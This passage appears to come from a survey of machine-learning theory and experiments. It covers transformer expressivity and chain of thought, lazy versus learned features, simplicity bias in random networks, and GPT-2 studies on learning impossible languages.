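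One problem that may lie outside TC⁰ is tracking a ball under one of five cups through a long list of swaps. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time, can do this with five states. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that a transformer that answers immediately cannot simulate every finite automaton unless TC⁰ equals a class called NC¹, which most theorists doubt. The automaton for the five cups is among the hardest to simulate. Under similar assumptions, such a transformer also can't determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

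These limits are less certain than the single unit's failure on XOR, because they depend on unproven conjectures. Nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The limits also concern inputs of unbounded length. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) gives a precise version for arithmetic, again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. For any number of layers and any polynomial limit on the network's width, there is some problem size, possibly an enormous one, at which no such transformer can evaluate arithmetic expressions in one pass.

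A modest increase in depth removes the obstacle for automata. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) shows that the number of layers need grow only with the logarithm of the longest input's length. In the cup game, a transformer can combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then combine those rearrangements in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. If each round took two layers, 40 layers would be enough for a million swaps. However, Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are difficult to train on automata and that their theorem therefore overestimates what these models learn.

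### What intermediate steps add

A transformer that generates text can produce other tokens, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Each one becomes part of the input for the next pass through the same weights. In the cup game, the transformer can write down the ball's position after every swap, so each pass needs only the last position and the next swap.

How much this adds depends on how many tokens the network generates before the answer. The table combines Merrill and Sabharwal's results with the later ones in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. The input has length n.

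| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every finite automaton, including the five cups |
| About n² | Whether a route exists in a network of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

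The last row corresponds to the universality that Rule and Piantadosi attribute to people in their reply to Fodor.

The proofs show how to make a transformer imitate a Turing machine. Each intermediate token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved along the tape. The tape is not stored, so the transformer calculates the machine's current position by adding up all the earlier moves, then finds the last time the machine was at that position and reads the symbol it wrote then.

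Attention complicates the addition because it produces averages, not sums. A machine at position 3 has an average move of 0.3 at step 10 but 0.15 if it is back there at step 20, so the same position gives different averages. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each average with 1 divided by the number of steps, which gives (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). Both pairs point in the same direction, so scaling them to the same length makes them identical. Transformers already contain a normalising operation that does almost exactly this.

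Merrill and Sabharwal assume that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and the intermediate steps. To show what transformers can do, they also assume a slightly modified normalisation and a form of attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. The upper limits on what transformers can do don't depend on these two additional assumptions. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight, and they usually round numbers to 16 or even 8 bits however long the text is.

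Later work uses more realistic assumptions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* keeps precision constant and lets the length of each token's list of numbers grow with the logarithm of the text's length. With T intermediate steps, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. However, the construction needs its own position encoding for each problem. Brösamle and Eckstein avoid this by letting both depth and width grow logarithmically, and use softmax attention with rounding. They calculate that a standard 16-bit format would be enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, whereas rounding can break some earlier constructions on short texts even at 32 bits.

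They also tested whether their theory predicts what models learn by training small transformers to imitate a search procedure for Sudoku puzzles. Models that periodically summarised their progress and continued from the summary alone reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the full record failed once it passed a certain length. Making the models larger helped with the longer records, as the theory suggests, but increasing precision from 16 to 32 bits had a negligible effect. These results are encouraging, but they come from one task and don't guarantee that training finds whatever a transformer can express.

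The functions a transformer can express depend on how people run it as well as on its architecture. The same weights can compute more when the model writes intermediate steps, and part of the computation then takes place in the text it writes.

### Learning with fixed features

Reachability also depends on whether training can change a network's internal features, the properties of the input that its hidden units encode. In the simplest case, it can't. Suppose a learner starts with a list of features φ₁(x), …, φₚ(x), and training sets only the weights a₁, …, aₚ in the sum

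f(x) = a₁φ₁(x) + … + aₚφₚ(x).

The learner can reach only weighted sums of the features it started with. If those features are x₁, x₂ and a constant, no weights give XOR. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a feature makes XOR reachable, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

Under certain conditions, a neural network turns into such a learner. Consider a network with m hidden units whose combined output is divided by √m, so that it stays at a reasonable size as m grows. Each weight then has an effect on the output of roughly 1/√m. All the weights together can change the output by a fixed amount even if each moves by only about 1/√m, so in a network with a million hidden units a typical weight moves by about a thousandth. After such small movements, the output is almost exactly

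f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σₖ (θₖ − θ₀ₖ) · ∂f(x; θ₀)/∂θₖ,

where θ₀ is the list of starting weights and θ the list of current ones. Each derivative measures how much the output for input x would change if one starting weight changed slightly. It depends only on the architecture and the starting weights, so it acts as a fixed feature, and training only determines how much of each feature to use.

The *neural tangent kernel* measures how similarly a network treats two inputs. It is calculated by multiplying each feature of one input by the same feature of the other and adding up the products. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) explains that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps, if the starting weights are suitably scaled. Learning in this limit is often called "lazy".

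A network in the lazy limit can only combine the features it had at the start, much as Fodor thought people can only combine built-in primitive concepts. It can still fit very complicated functions, because an infinitely wide network starts with infinitely many features. The main effect of the restriction is that learning takes more data or a larger network.

St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that "lazy" is an exaggeration even here. Each hidden unit's activation barely changes, but there are so many units that their combined change does not vanish. They prove that the last hidden layer's activations change during training, and find the same in experiments with very wide networks. But the output still follows the fixed kernel, so these changes don't let training reach functions that the initial features rule out.

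Other starting scales and larger training steps allow the features themselves to change, which is called feature learning. NETtalk's separate groups for vowels and consonants are an example. The theoretical question is whether feature learning lets a network learn functions that no fixed set of features of manageable size could approximate.

### Parity and the cost of fixed features

Answering this question requires a way to count how many fixed features a class of functions needs. The *dimension complexity* of a class is the smallest number p for which a single list of p features, which can be anything, works for every function in the class. A list works for a function if some weighted sum of its features is positive wherever the function is 1 and negative wherever it is 0.

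The 16 functions of two binary inputs have dimension complexity 4. The features 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ are enough, and three features can't produce all 16 sign patterns on the four input pairs.

The number of features needed grows much faster for parity. Suppose a hidden rule selects some of an input's d bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. There are 2ᵈ such rules, one for each possible selection. A single known rule needs only one feature, the rule itself. But if the same features must work for every rule, the standard lower bound on their number is 2^(d/2), so 100 bits require at least 2⁵⁰ features, or about a million billion.

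A different algorithm learns the rule easily. Let sᵢ be 1 if the rule selects bit i and 0 if not. Every training example then gives one equation, in which only odd and even matter. With three bits, suppose the examples are these:

- 110 has answer 1, so s₁ + s₂ is odd
- 011 has answer 1, so s₂ + s₃ is odd
- 111 has answer 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even

The first and last equations give s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the rule selects bits 1 and 3. This is Gaussian elimination, the usual school method for solving simultaneous equations. It needs only about d examples and d³ operations.

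A network with a hidden layer of d units, built like the three-unit parity network described earlier, can express any of these rules. But researchers strongly believe that ordinary gradient training cannot find them efficiently. Any two different rules agree on exactly half of all inputs. If the true rule selects 50 bits and the network has found 49 of them, its answers on random inputs are still no better than guesses. The error therefore gives almost no indication of how to adjust the weights.

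Training can fail to learn parity even when the examples contain enough information, since Gaussian elimination can learn it from the same examples. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, points out that theorists have designed highly specialised networks whose training imitates Gaussian elimination, so parity is not beyond gradient descent in principle. The belief that parity is unreachable concerns the kinds of network that people actually use.

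### A class that learned features handle more cheaply

On parity, gradient training seems to do no better than fixed features. On other problems, theorists have proved that feature learning has an advantage, but their proofs assume a particular distribution of inputs, such as bits chosen at random. Feldman and colleagues asked in 2026 whether the advantage disappears when a network has to succeed on every distribution. They proposed that, in that case, any natural network trained by gradient descent might need at least as much time as the dimension complexity, up to a constant factor. Barzilai's recent preprint gives a counterexample.

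Each input consists of m blocks of m² bits. For each block, the function to learn has one conjunction, which is a list of required values for some of the block's bits (for example, bit 1 must be 1 and bit 3 must be 0). The function outputs "yes" if the input satisfies at least one of the m conjunctions. Earlier work by Patel, building on Razborov and Sherstov, shows that the class of such functions has dimension complexity at least 2^(cm) for some constant c.

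Barzilai uses a network with a separate group of ReLU units for each block. Each group has two inputs per bit, one that is on when the bit is 1 and another that is on when it is 0, so exactly m² inputs are on in every block. The weights start as small random numbers, and the offsets are spread over a wide range.

Training begins with a single step on the hidden layer. The algorithm takes a batch of labelled examples and calculates the slope of the error with respect to each hidden weight, adding random noise to each unit's offset for each example. It then moves each weight by exactly 1 in the direction that lowers the error, or leaves it alone if the slope is zero. The noise is used only to calculate the slopes.

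The noise matters because a ReLU unit contributes to the slope only for examples that switch it on. In a very wide network, the noise will by chance switch some units on for just a few "yes" examples and off for all other examples. If such a unit also has a positive output weight, the step adds 1 to its weight for each bit value that occurs in those examples. Its weights for all other bit values stay near zero.

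For example, suppose the blocks have four bits and the conjunction requires bit 1 to be 1 and bit 3 to be 0. Suppose also that a unit was on for two examples, whose blocks were 1001 and 1100. Both blocks have 1 for bit 1 and 0 for bit 3, but they differ in bits 2 and 4. The unit therefore ends up with weights near 0 for "bit 1 is 0" and "bit 3 is 1", and weights near 1 for all other bit values.

The unit's weighted sum is about 4 for the new block 1101 and about 2 for 0110, which breaks both requirements. In general, the sum is four minus the number of bits in the block whose values never appeared in those positions in the unit's examples. The unit now counts bit values, and the data determine which ones it counts.

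These counters can also count harmless differences. If the unit had been on only for 1001, for example, it would have counted the differences in 1100, even though 1100 satisfies the conjunction. The proof therefore selects small sets of satisfying examples for which the count is usually low when the conjunction holds. It then combines many counters with different offsets into a function that is close to 1 when the conjunction holds and close to 0 otherwise.

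For the rest of training, the algorithm freezes the hidden layer and changes only the output weights, using ordinary gradient descent on one fresh example at a time. With the hidden features fixed, this problem has no local minima worse than the best solution, and standard theory guarantees that training comes close to the best weights. If fᵢ is the combined function for block i, then −1 + 2(f₁ + … + fₘ) is about −1 when no conjunction holds and at least about 1 when at least one does.

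The running time depends on a trade-off in r, the largest count the construction has to handle. If r is small, the set of satisfying examples must be larger, and noise is very unlikely to switch on a unit for exactly that set. If r is large, the output layer must combine many more units to separate a count of zero from all the other counts up to r. These two effects contribute about m²/r and √r to the logarithm of the network's width. Setting r to about m^(4/3) makes both terms about m^(2/3).

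For an error rate ε, the two bounds are:

- training time of the network: at most exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε)))
- number of fixed features needed: at least 2^(cm)

Here O(…) hides a constant factor. Since m grows faster than m^(2/3) times any power of log m, the network's advantage eventually exceeds any polynomial factor. After the hidden-layer step, the network also learns with fixed features, but it needs far fewer of them because the examples have determined them.

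The theorem doesn't guarantee an advantage on any problem of practical size, although the actual training time may be much lower than the bound. If all the constants were 1 and we ignored ε, then for m above 3, m^(2/3) log² m would fall below m only once m passed about 24 million, and an input would then have more than 10²² bits. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, while dimension complexity requires the right answer on all of them.

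The network's built-in wiring also separates the blocks, so the network doesn't have to discover which bits belong together. The training method is simple, but Barzilai chose its noise and two separate stages to make the proof work. It is an open question whether ordinary gradient descent without added noise can achieve the same. The theorem therefore supports an intermediate position, in which learning creates useful features that would be impractical to supply in advance, and built-in structure helps by narrowing the search.

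### How training reshapes the features

Barzilai's theorem shows that one step can produce useful features. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) describes more precisely how such a step changes the features available to the output layer. The paper studies a network with one hidden layer and inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions. The correct output depends only on the input's position along one direction, w*, which the network has to discover.

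Before training, the hidden weights point in all directions equally. One large gradient step shifts them towards w*. The new weights behave approximately like random weights drawn from a distribution stretched along w*, with a shape given by the matrix

Γ = A·I + B·w*w*ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, A is the spread in every direction and B is the extra spread along w*. Using these new features has the same effect as stretching the inputs and keeping the old ones. If A = 1 and B = 8, the network treats inputs as if distances along w* were √9 = 3 times as long, while distances in all other directions stay the same. Differences that matter for the answer become easier to detect.

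Lobo and colleagues show that the step strengthens existing features and also mixes some of the most prominent ones, combining one that depends only on the input's overall length with one that depends on the square of its position along w*. Larger training steps produce larger changes. In this setting, networks can learn the function from a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, whereas methods with fixed features can't learn it to arbitrary precision from that much data.

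They also cite a result about networks with one hidden layer. Each possible distribution of hidden weights defines a space of functions available to a learner that keeps those features fixed. The union of these spaces is the whole class of functions that such networks can learn efficiently from data. Training does not change this class. A lazy network stays in the space defined by its starting weights, while feature learning moves the network to another space.

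The analysis mainly covers the first step of training and a simple kind of target. The target must have an overall upward or downward trend along w*, because the first step follows that trend. The theorem does not cover targets without such a trend, like the parity rules.

Learned features can also affect how well a network handles new data. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, bound the difference between a network's error on its training answers and on fresh answers to the same inputs. Their bound uses an effective dimension, which counts the directions in which the trained features vary substantially. In the simplest case, the formula is

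d = Σⱼ (μⱼ / (μⱼ + λ))²,

where μⱼ is the amount of variation in direction j and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With variations of 1, 1 and 0.001 and a penalty of 0.1, the effective dimension is about 1.65, even though there are three directions. The lower it is, the smaller the possible difference in error. Analyses based on the neural tangent kernel usually calculate this quantity from the starting weights, whereas Kharel and colleagues calculate it after training, when the features may vary in far fewer directions.

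Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, argue that the strength of feature learning, meaning how much a network's internal representations change, is separate from how well the network generalizes. They also distinguish this strength from the quality of the features, which they measure by subtracting the network's error on new data from the error of its own neural tangent kernel trained on the same examples.

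On one task, the network and its kernel performed similarly up to about 1,000 training examples, after which the network's error became orders of magnitude smaller than the kernel's. The task uses staircase functions, which are sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ in which each term builds on the one before. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the network and its kernel stayed close until about 10,000 examples.

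Göring and colleagues tested whether strong feature learning indicates good features by training some networks on correct labels and others on randomly shuffled ones. Nothing learned from shuffled labels can help with new cases. On the photographs, the kernel changed during training in much the same way with either kind of label. On the staircase functions, it changed more with correct labels once there were about 3,000 examples. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference but left the error on new data largely unchanged.

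A measure based on the last hidden layer also failed to distinguish correct labels from shuffled ones. A network can also generalize well while hardly changing its features, if the ones it starts with already suit the task. These experiments test particular measures on a few tasks, so a better measure might still predict generalization. But a network that memorizes random labels also reorganizes its hidden layers, so a change in features does not by itself show that the network has gained a concept it can apply to new cases.

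## Experiments on which functions and languages networks learn easily

Many functions can fit the same training data, and theorems rarely show which one a particular network will learn. Experiments can measure this, for example by counting how often random weights produce each function, or by training the same architecture on natural and artificial languages and comparing how well and how quickly it learns them.

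### Counting functions with random weights

We can calculate exactly how often the single unit from the XOR example computes each function when its two weights and its offset are drawn at random from the same bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Each of the two constant functions comes up 27.7% of the time, each function that copies an input 4.8%, and AND only 1.5%. If the unit's 14 possible functions were equally likely, each would come up 7% of the time. So even before training, the unit is more likely to compute some functions than others, and it can never compute XOR or its negation.

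In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues used this method on much larger networks, with seven binary inputs and ten layers of up to 40 units. Seven binary inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The networks are large enough to express all of them, so no hard limit can explain why one function is more common than another.

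For each setting, Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million sets of random weights and recorded the function each set produced. The prior probability of a function f, written P(f), is the probability that random weights compute it. Some functions came up many times, and these tended to be simple. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of getting any function twice in 100 million draws would be less than 1 in 10²².

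To measure simplicity, Mingard and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs in a fixed order, as a string of 0s and 1s. They calculated the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a compression method that looks for stretches repeated from earlier in the string. A string of 128 zeros has very low complexity, and a string without any pattern has high complexity. This measure stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and which no algorithm can compute in general.

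The prior probability falls exponentially as complexity rises:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants. If a is 1, ten more units of complexity lower the highest possible probability by a factor of about 1,000. The formula sets only a ceiling, so a simple function can still be rare. A short description also doesn't guarantee that training will find a function easily, as parity shows.

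### Weakening the bias

Each simple function is more probable than each complex one, but there are far fewer simple functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so there are about 2⁸⁰ times as many functions of complexity 100 as of complexity 20. If probability falls as 2^(−K), each of the complex functions is 2⁸⁰ times less likely, so the two groups are equally probable overall. If it falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), the complex group is 2⁸ = 256 times as probable as the simple one. A small change in the bias toward simple functions can therefore greatly change which functions a network tends to compute.

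Earlier studies had found the same bias but could not vary it much, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalize well. Mingard and colleagues varied it by changing the standard deviation of the random weights in networks whose units apply the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), the S-shaped curve from the XOR example. When the standard deviation is 1, the bias almost exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions. Increasing it to 8 puts the network in a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Random weights then produce complex functions much more often, even though the architecture is the same. In ReLU networks, the standard deviation makes little difference.

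Larger weights weaken the bias toward simple functions but don't remove it. Mingard and colleagues estimate that even when the weights have a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But this bias is too weak to offset the enormous number of complex functions.

They then trained networks of both kinds on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the test. Networks that started with small weights made far fewer errors than those that started with large weights when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The small-weight networks typically found functions simpler than the target, and the large-weight networks found functions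 that were too complex.

Mingard and colleagues also compared this soft preference with a hard limit by excluding every function above a chosen complexity. A learner with no preferences had the lowest error when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and its error rose steadily as the limit increased. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity hardly changed the error of the small-weight networks, because they rarely found the more complex functions.

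In 10,000 samples for one target, the small-weight networks found no function with complexity above about 70, and the large-weight networks found none below about 70. Both kinds of network could express all of these functions, so the result is good evidence for the view, shared by Wilson and by Futrell and Mahowald, that soft preferences can matter more than the limits of the hypothesis space.

### Predicting what training will find

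The prior describes a network before training. To predict what it will compute afterwards, Mingard and colleagues combined the prior with the training data using Bayes' rule:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) · P(f) / P(S).

Here S is the training set. P(S | f) is 1 if f gives the right answer for every training example, and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit S. So the data eliminate the functions that don't fit, and the prior determines the relative probabilities of those that remain.

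A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits a random training set of m examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits only about 0.1% of the time, while one that is wrong on 1 input out of 128 fits about 61% of the time.

There are too many functions to apply this formula to each one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. For each level of complexity, they averaged (1 − ε)^m over the five functions closest to the target. They then multiplied this average, which depends only on the data, by the level's prior probability, which depends only on the network. They compared these predictions with the functions that gradient descent found from 1,000 different starting points and training sets. The predictions matched the main trends for three target functions, several training set sizes, and both small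 and large starting weights.

Gradient descent therefore found roughly the functions that someone would get by repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) explains why such guessing could work. If a fraction p of all weight settings fits the training data, finding one takes about 1/p guesses on average. For a simple target, p can be large enough that a few guesses will do.

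Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). Larger starting weights made random networks compute more complex functions and made trained networks generalize worse. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter or half of the digits, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of small starting weights shrank. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the evidence is only that the trends resemble those in the small system.

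The experiments help explain why networks with far more weights than training examples can generalize at all. Mingard and colleagues don't claim to explain why one successful network does better than another, and they expect training to add further biases. They didn't manage to make the bias much stronger than usual, so they tested only the effect of weakening it.

A stronger simplicity bias would not always help. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work in which researchers used transformers' extreme simplicity bias to construct noisy datasets that transformers fail to learn. It also mentions networks with unusual activation functions that favour complex functions instead, so simplicity bias depends on the network's design.

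Whether a function counts as simple also depends on how complexity is measured. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical paper that discusses this work, points out that any predictor people can build must use a computable measure of description length, which rules out Kolmogorov complexity itself. Mingard and colleagues found similar results with other complexity measures, so the finding doesn't depend on Lempel-Ziv compression. But we can't use any of these measures to determine whether a function that is simple for a network corresponds to a concept that is simple for people. For the same reason, we can't determine whether fine-tuning favours general over narrow misalignment by measuring the complexity of a 128-digit string.

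### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

Language allows a closer comparison between what networks and people favour. The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that humans are born with a "universal grammar" that limits the languages they can learn. On this view, for example, no human language has rules that depend on counting words, because grammar works with nested phrases rather than word positions. Linguists call a language that breaks such limits "impossible". In a 2023 newspaper article, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

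At the time, the main experimental evidence was a 2020 study in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on text with unnatural features such as reversed sentences. The networks still learned to match verbs with singular and plural subjects. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) aimed to test the claim more thoroughly by changing English in several ways. The examples below apply their rules to the sentence "She reads three old books every week", treating each word as one token.

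| Variant | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | books week she old every reads three |
| Shuffle by length | One fixed random order for all sentences of the same length | old she week three reads every books |
| Local shuffle | The same reordering within each group of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | three she reads every old books week |
| Even-odd | Every other token first, then the rest | she three books week reads old every |
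| Partial reversal | The tokens after a randomly placed marker run backwards | she reads [R] week every books old three |
| Full reversal | The whole sentence runs backwards | week every books old three [R] reads she |
| Counted marker | The verb loses its ending, and a marker for singular or plural appears four words or tokens later | she read three old books every [S] week |

Each group of variants had its own control: ordinary English for the shuffled languages, English with the marker [R] for the reversed ones, and a version with [S] directly after the verb for the counting ones.

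For each language, Kallini and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-2 small, a transformer with about 117 million weights, from scratch. The text came from BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words of English designed to resemble what a child might hear or read. They tested each model on 10,000 new sentences at several points during training.

Their main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. If a model gives the next token a probability p, the *surprisal* of that token is −log₂ p bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/16 would have an average surprisal of 4 bits and a perplexity of 16, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

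After about 500 training steps, the languages clearly differed in perplexity. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the shuffles by length and then the local shuffles, which were easier when the shuffled groups were smaller. Each control had the lowest perplexity among the languages it was compared with, but the gap was much smaller for the reversed languages than for the shuffles, and only slight for the languages with counted markers.

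Perplexity averages over every token, so it can hide how well a model has learned a particular rule. Kallini and colleagues therefore also measured surprisal at the singular and plural markers. The models predicted the markers best when they came directly after the verb, as in the natural rule, less well when they came four tokens later, and worst when they came four words later. But the models also learned the counting rules, so GPT-2's architecture and training don't prevent it from learning these supposedly impossible rules.

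A third experiment examined how the models tracked whether the subject was singular or plural. The researchers ran a model on a sentence with a singular subject, then replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence with a plural subject. If the model then predicted the plural marker, those activations must have affected the prediction. In all three languages with verb markers, the number information was first at the subject's position, then moved to the position just before the marker after about the third layer. So the models *possessed* a representation of number in the sense that later computation used it, even when the rule for placing the marker was unnatural. Models trained on the natural rule developed this arrangement earlier in training.

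Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 favours English because words that help predict each other tend to be close together, a property called information locality. A model that predicts text one token at a time benefits when the useful evidence is nearby. Local shuffles keep most related words close, but shuffling the whole sentence scatters them. If this explanation is right, the bias suits language but is not specific to it.

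### What makes a shuffled language hard

The random shuffle is the least informative comparison, because it would be harder for any learner. A sentence of ten different tokens can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. If the order is random, even a perfect predictor needs up to log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 extra bits per sentence, or about 2.2 per token, which can make the perplexity up to 4.5 times as high.

This doesn't apply to a shuffle by length. Each English sentence has exactly one shuffled version, so a predictor that had learned both English and the shuffling rule could give the shuffled sentence the same probability as the original. Any difference in perplexity comes from what the model failed to learn. The same is true of the local shuffles, the even-odd order and the reversals, provided the marker's position is equally random in the control.

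To learn a shuffle by length, a learner still has to discover a separate order for each sentence length. Listing all the orders for sentences of up to 100 tokens would take about 23,000 bits, or less than 3 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with 100 million words of text. But GPT-2 processes text from left to right, without direct access to how long a sentence will be, so a rule that is short to write down may still suit this architecture poorly.

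### Tests in more languages

A bias towards English might reflect some peculiarity of English. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages from four families. The researchers used translations of the same sentences, about 10 million words in English, so every model received the same content. They built nine impossible variants of each language. Eight were shuffles, including one that swapped each pair of neighbouring tokens, and the ninth was full reversal. They trained three models on each language or variant and again measured perplexity during training.

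In 11 of the 12 languages, the natural version had lower average perplexity than all its variants at every point checked. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens gave slightly lower perplexity than the natural version, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. By late in training, some of the differences had shrunk or become statistically insignificant in some languages, including French, Italian and Portuguese.

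GPT-2 usually had lower perplexity on a language than on distorted versions of it, but no single perplexity threshold cleanly separated natural languages from impossible ones. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell natural languages from impossible ones using perplexity alone, and it scored 0.75 on a measure where 1 means perfect separation.

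Yang and colleagues also tested less drastic changes to word order than shuffling. English noun phrases usually run determiner, number, adjective, noun, as in "the three interesting books". They imposed five fixed orders on English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese, including two that no known language uses, such as "books three the interesting". Models had lower perplexity on all five than on the natural languages, though the difference was significant only in English.

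Yang and colleagues suspect that this happened because real languages have exceptions, such as "a beautiful five days", and a fixed order removes them, making the altered text more predictable even if the order itself is no easier to learn. They did not test this explanation. Because earlier work had found that perplexity and more targeted tests can disagree, they also tested the models on pairs of sentences that differed only in noun-phrase order. Models trained on natural text chose the order they had been trained on more reliably than models trained on the two unattested orders did. GPT-2 did favour attested orders on this test, so whether it appears to share a human preference can depend on the measure.

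### A study that found no boundary

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, reached a more negative conclusion. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages, using 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each, and made six variants of every language:

- a shuffle by sentence length
- a swap of each pair of neighbouring tokens
- partial reversal
- full reversal
- a swap of only the first and third tokens
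- a marker three tokens after each verb

They recorded perplexity every 100 batches and calculated the average difference between the natural and altered curves, which gave 54 comparisons. If GPT-2 learned both versions equally easily, the natural one should have had lower average perplexity in about 27 comparisons, and it did in 28. Most of the paired curves almost coincided. The natural version had lower average perplexity in eight of nine languages when the alteration swapped neighbouring tokens, but in only two of nine when it reversed the full order, and likewise in two of nine when it swapped the first and third tokens.

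Perplexity also varied much more between languages than between a language and its variants. Russian and Italian, for example, were harder than all the other languages and their variants. Ziv and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 lacks the innate biases that Chomsky thinks shape human languages.

Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Yang and colleagues and Kallini and colleagues divided text into tokens with ready-made tools that often split words, so a shuffle could scatter the pieces of a single word across the sentence. For example, GPT-2 divides "bookshelf", which appears in Kallini and colleagues' example sentence, into three tokens. Ziv and colleagues split text at spaces, so words stayed whole and shuffling destroyed less of the local pattern. They also used different texts and, unlike the earlier studies, did not gradually increase the step size at the start of training.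 Ziv and colleagues concede that such choices could reverse the results, but argue that a good test of human-like bias should not be so sensitive to them.

The results for full reversal are particularly inconsistent. Kallini and colleagues found a small disadvantage, and Ziv and colleagues found none in most languages. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a large disadvantage: GPT-2 small had a final error of 1.81 on reversed text and 0.83 on natural text. But that study trained only one model in each condition, so it cannot show how much the result would vary between runs.

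### The dispute over what the results mean

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the experiments with impossible languages support Chomsky. Kallini and colleagues' models learned several of these languages almost as easily as English. The harder ones were either random or required a different rule for every sentence length, so their difficulty is unsurprising. By the no-free-lunch theorem, any learner must do badly on some kinds of data, so a model's failure to learn some impossible languages proves little, but one success is enough to show that it lacks a limit that humans have. Bowers and Mitchell add that language models need vastly more text than children do, as one would expect if the models lacked the right innate biases.

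Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the 2024 study, reply that every impossible variant in it was harder to learn than English, not just two. This is correct, but Bowers and Mitchell are also right that many of the differences were small. The no-free-lunch argument proves less than Bowers and Mitchell suggest, because the theorem doesn't determine which data a particular learner will find hard. It is consistent with a network learning shuffled English more easily than English. It is therefore informative that GPT-2 usually learns English more easily, though the random shuffle contributes nothing to this evidence.

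Futrell and Mahowald also reject the idea that a good model must fail to learn impossible languages. They cite a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. If people can do this, learning an impossible language can't by itself show that a network is unlike a person.

Ziv and colleagues mention that other researchers instead cite the same study as evidence that the brain uses different regions for possible and impossible languages. If so, people might learn an impossible language as a puzzle, using general reasoning rather than their ability for grammar. GPT-2 seems to differ, since Kallini and colleagues found the same internal arrangement for natural and counted markers. But comparing brain regions measures something different from replacing activations, so this contrast is only suggestive.

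Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, point out that evidence from people is also limited because participants in experiments with invented languages are influenced by the languages they already speak, and raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical. They propose using language models to look for biases that might explain human languages, and changing the architecture when its biases differ from ours. For example, a transformer has almost perfect memory for long stretches of text, and limiting that memory might strengthen its bias towards local patterns.

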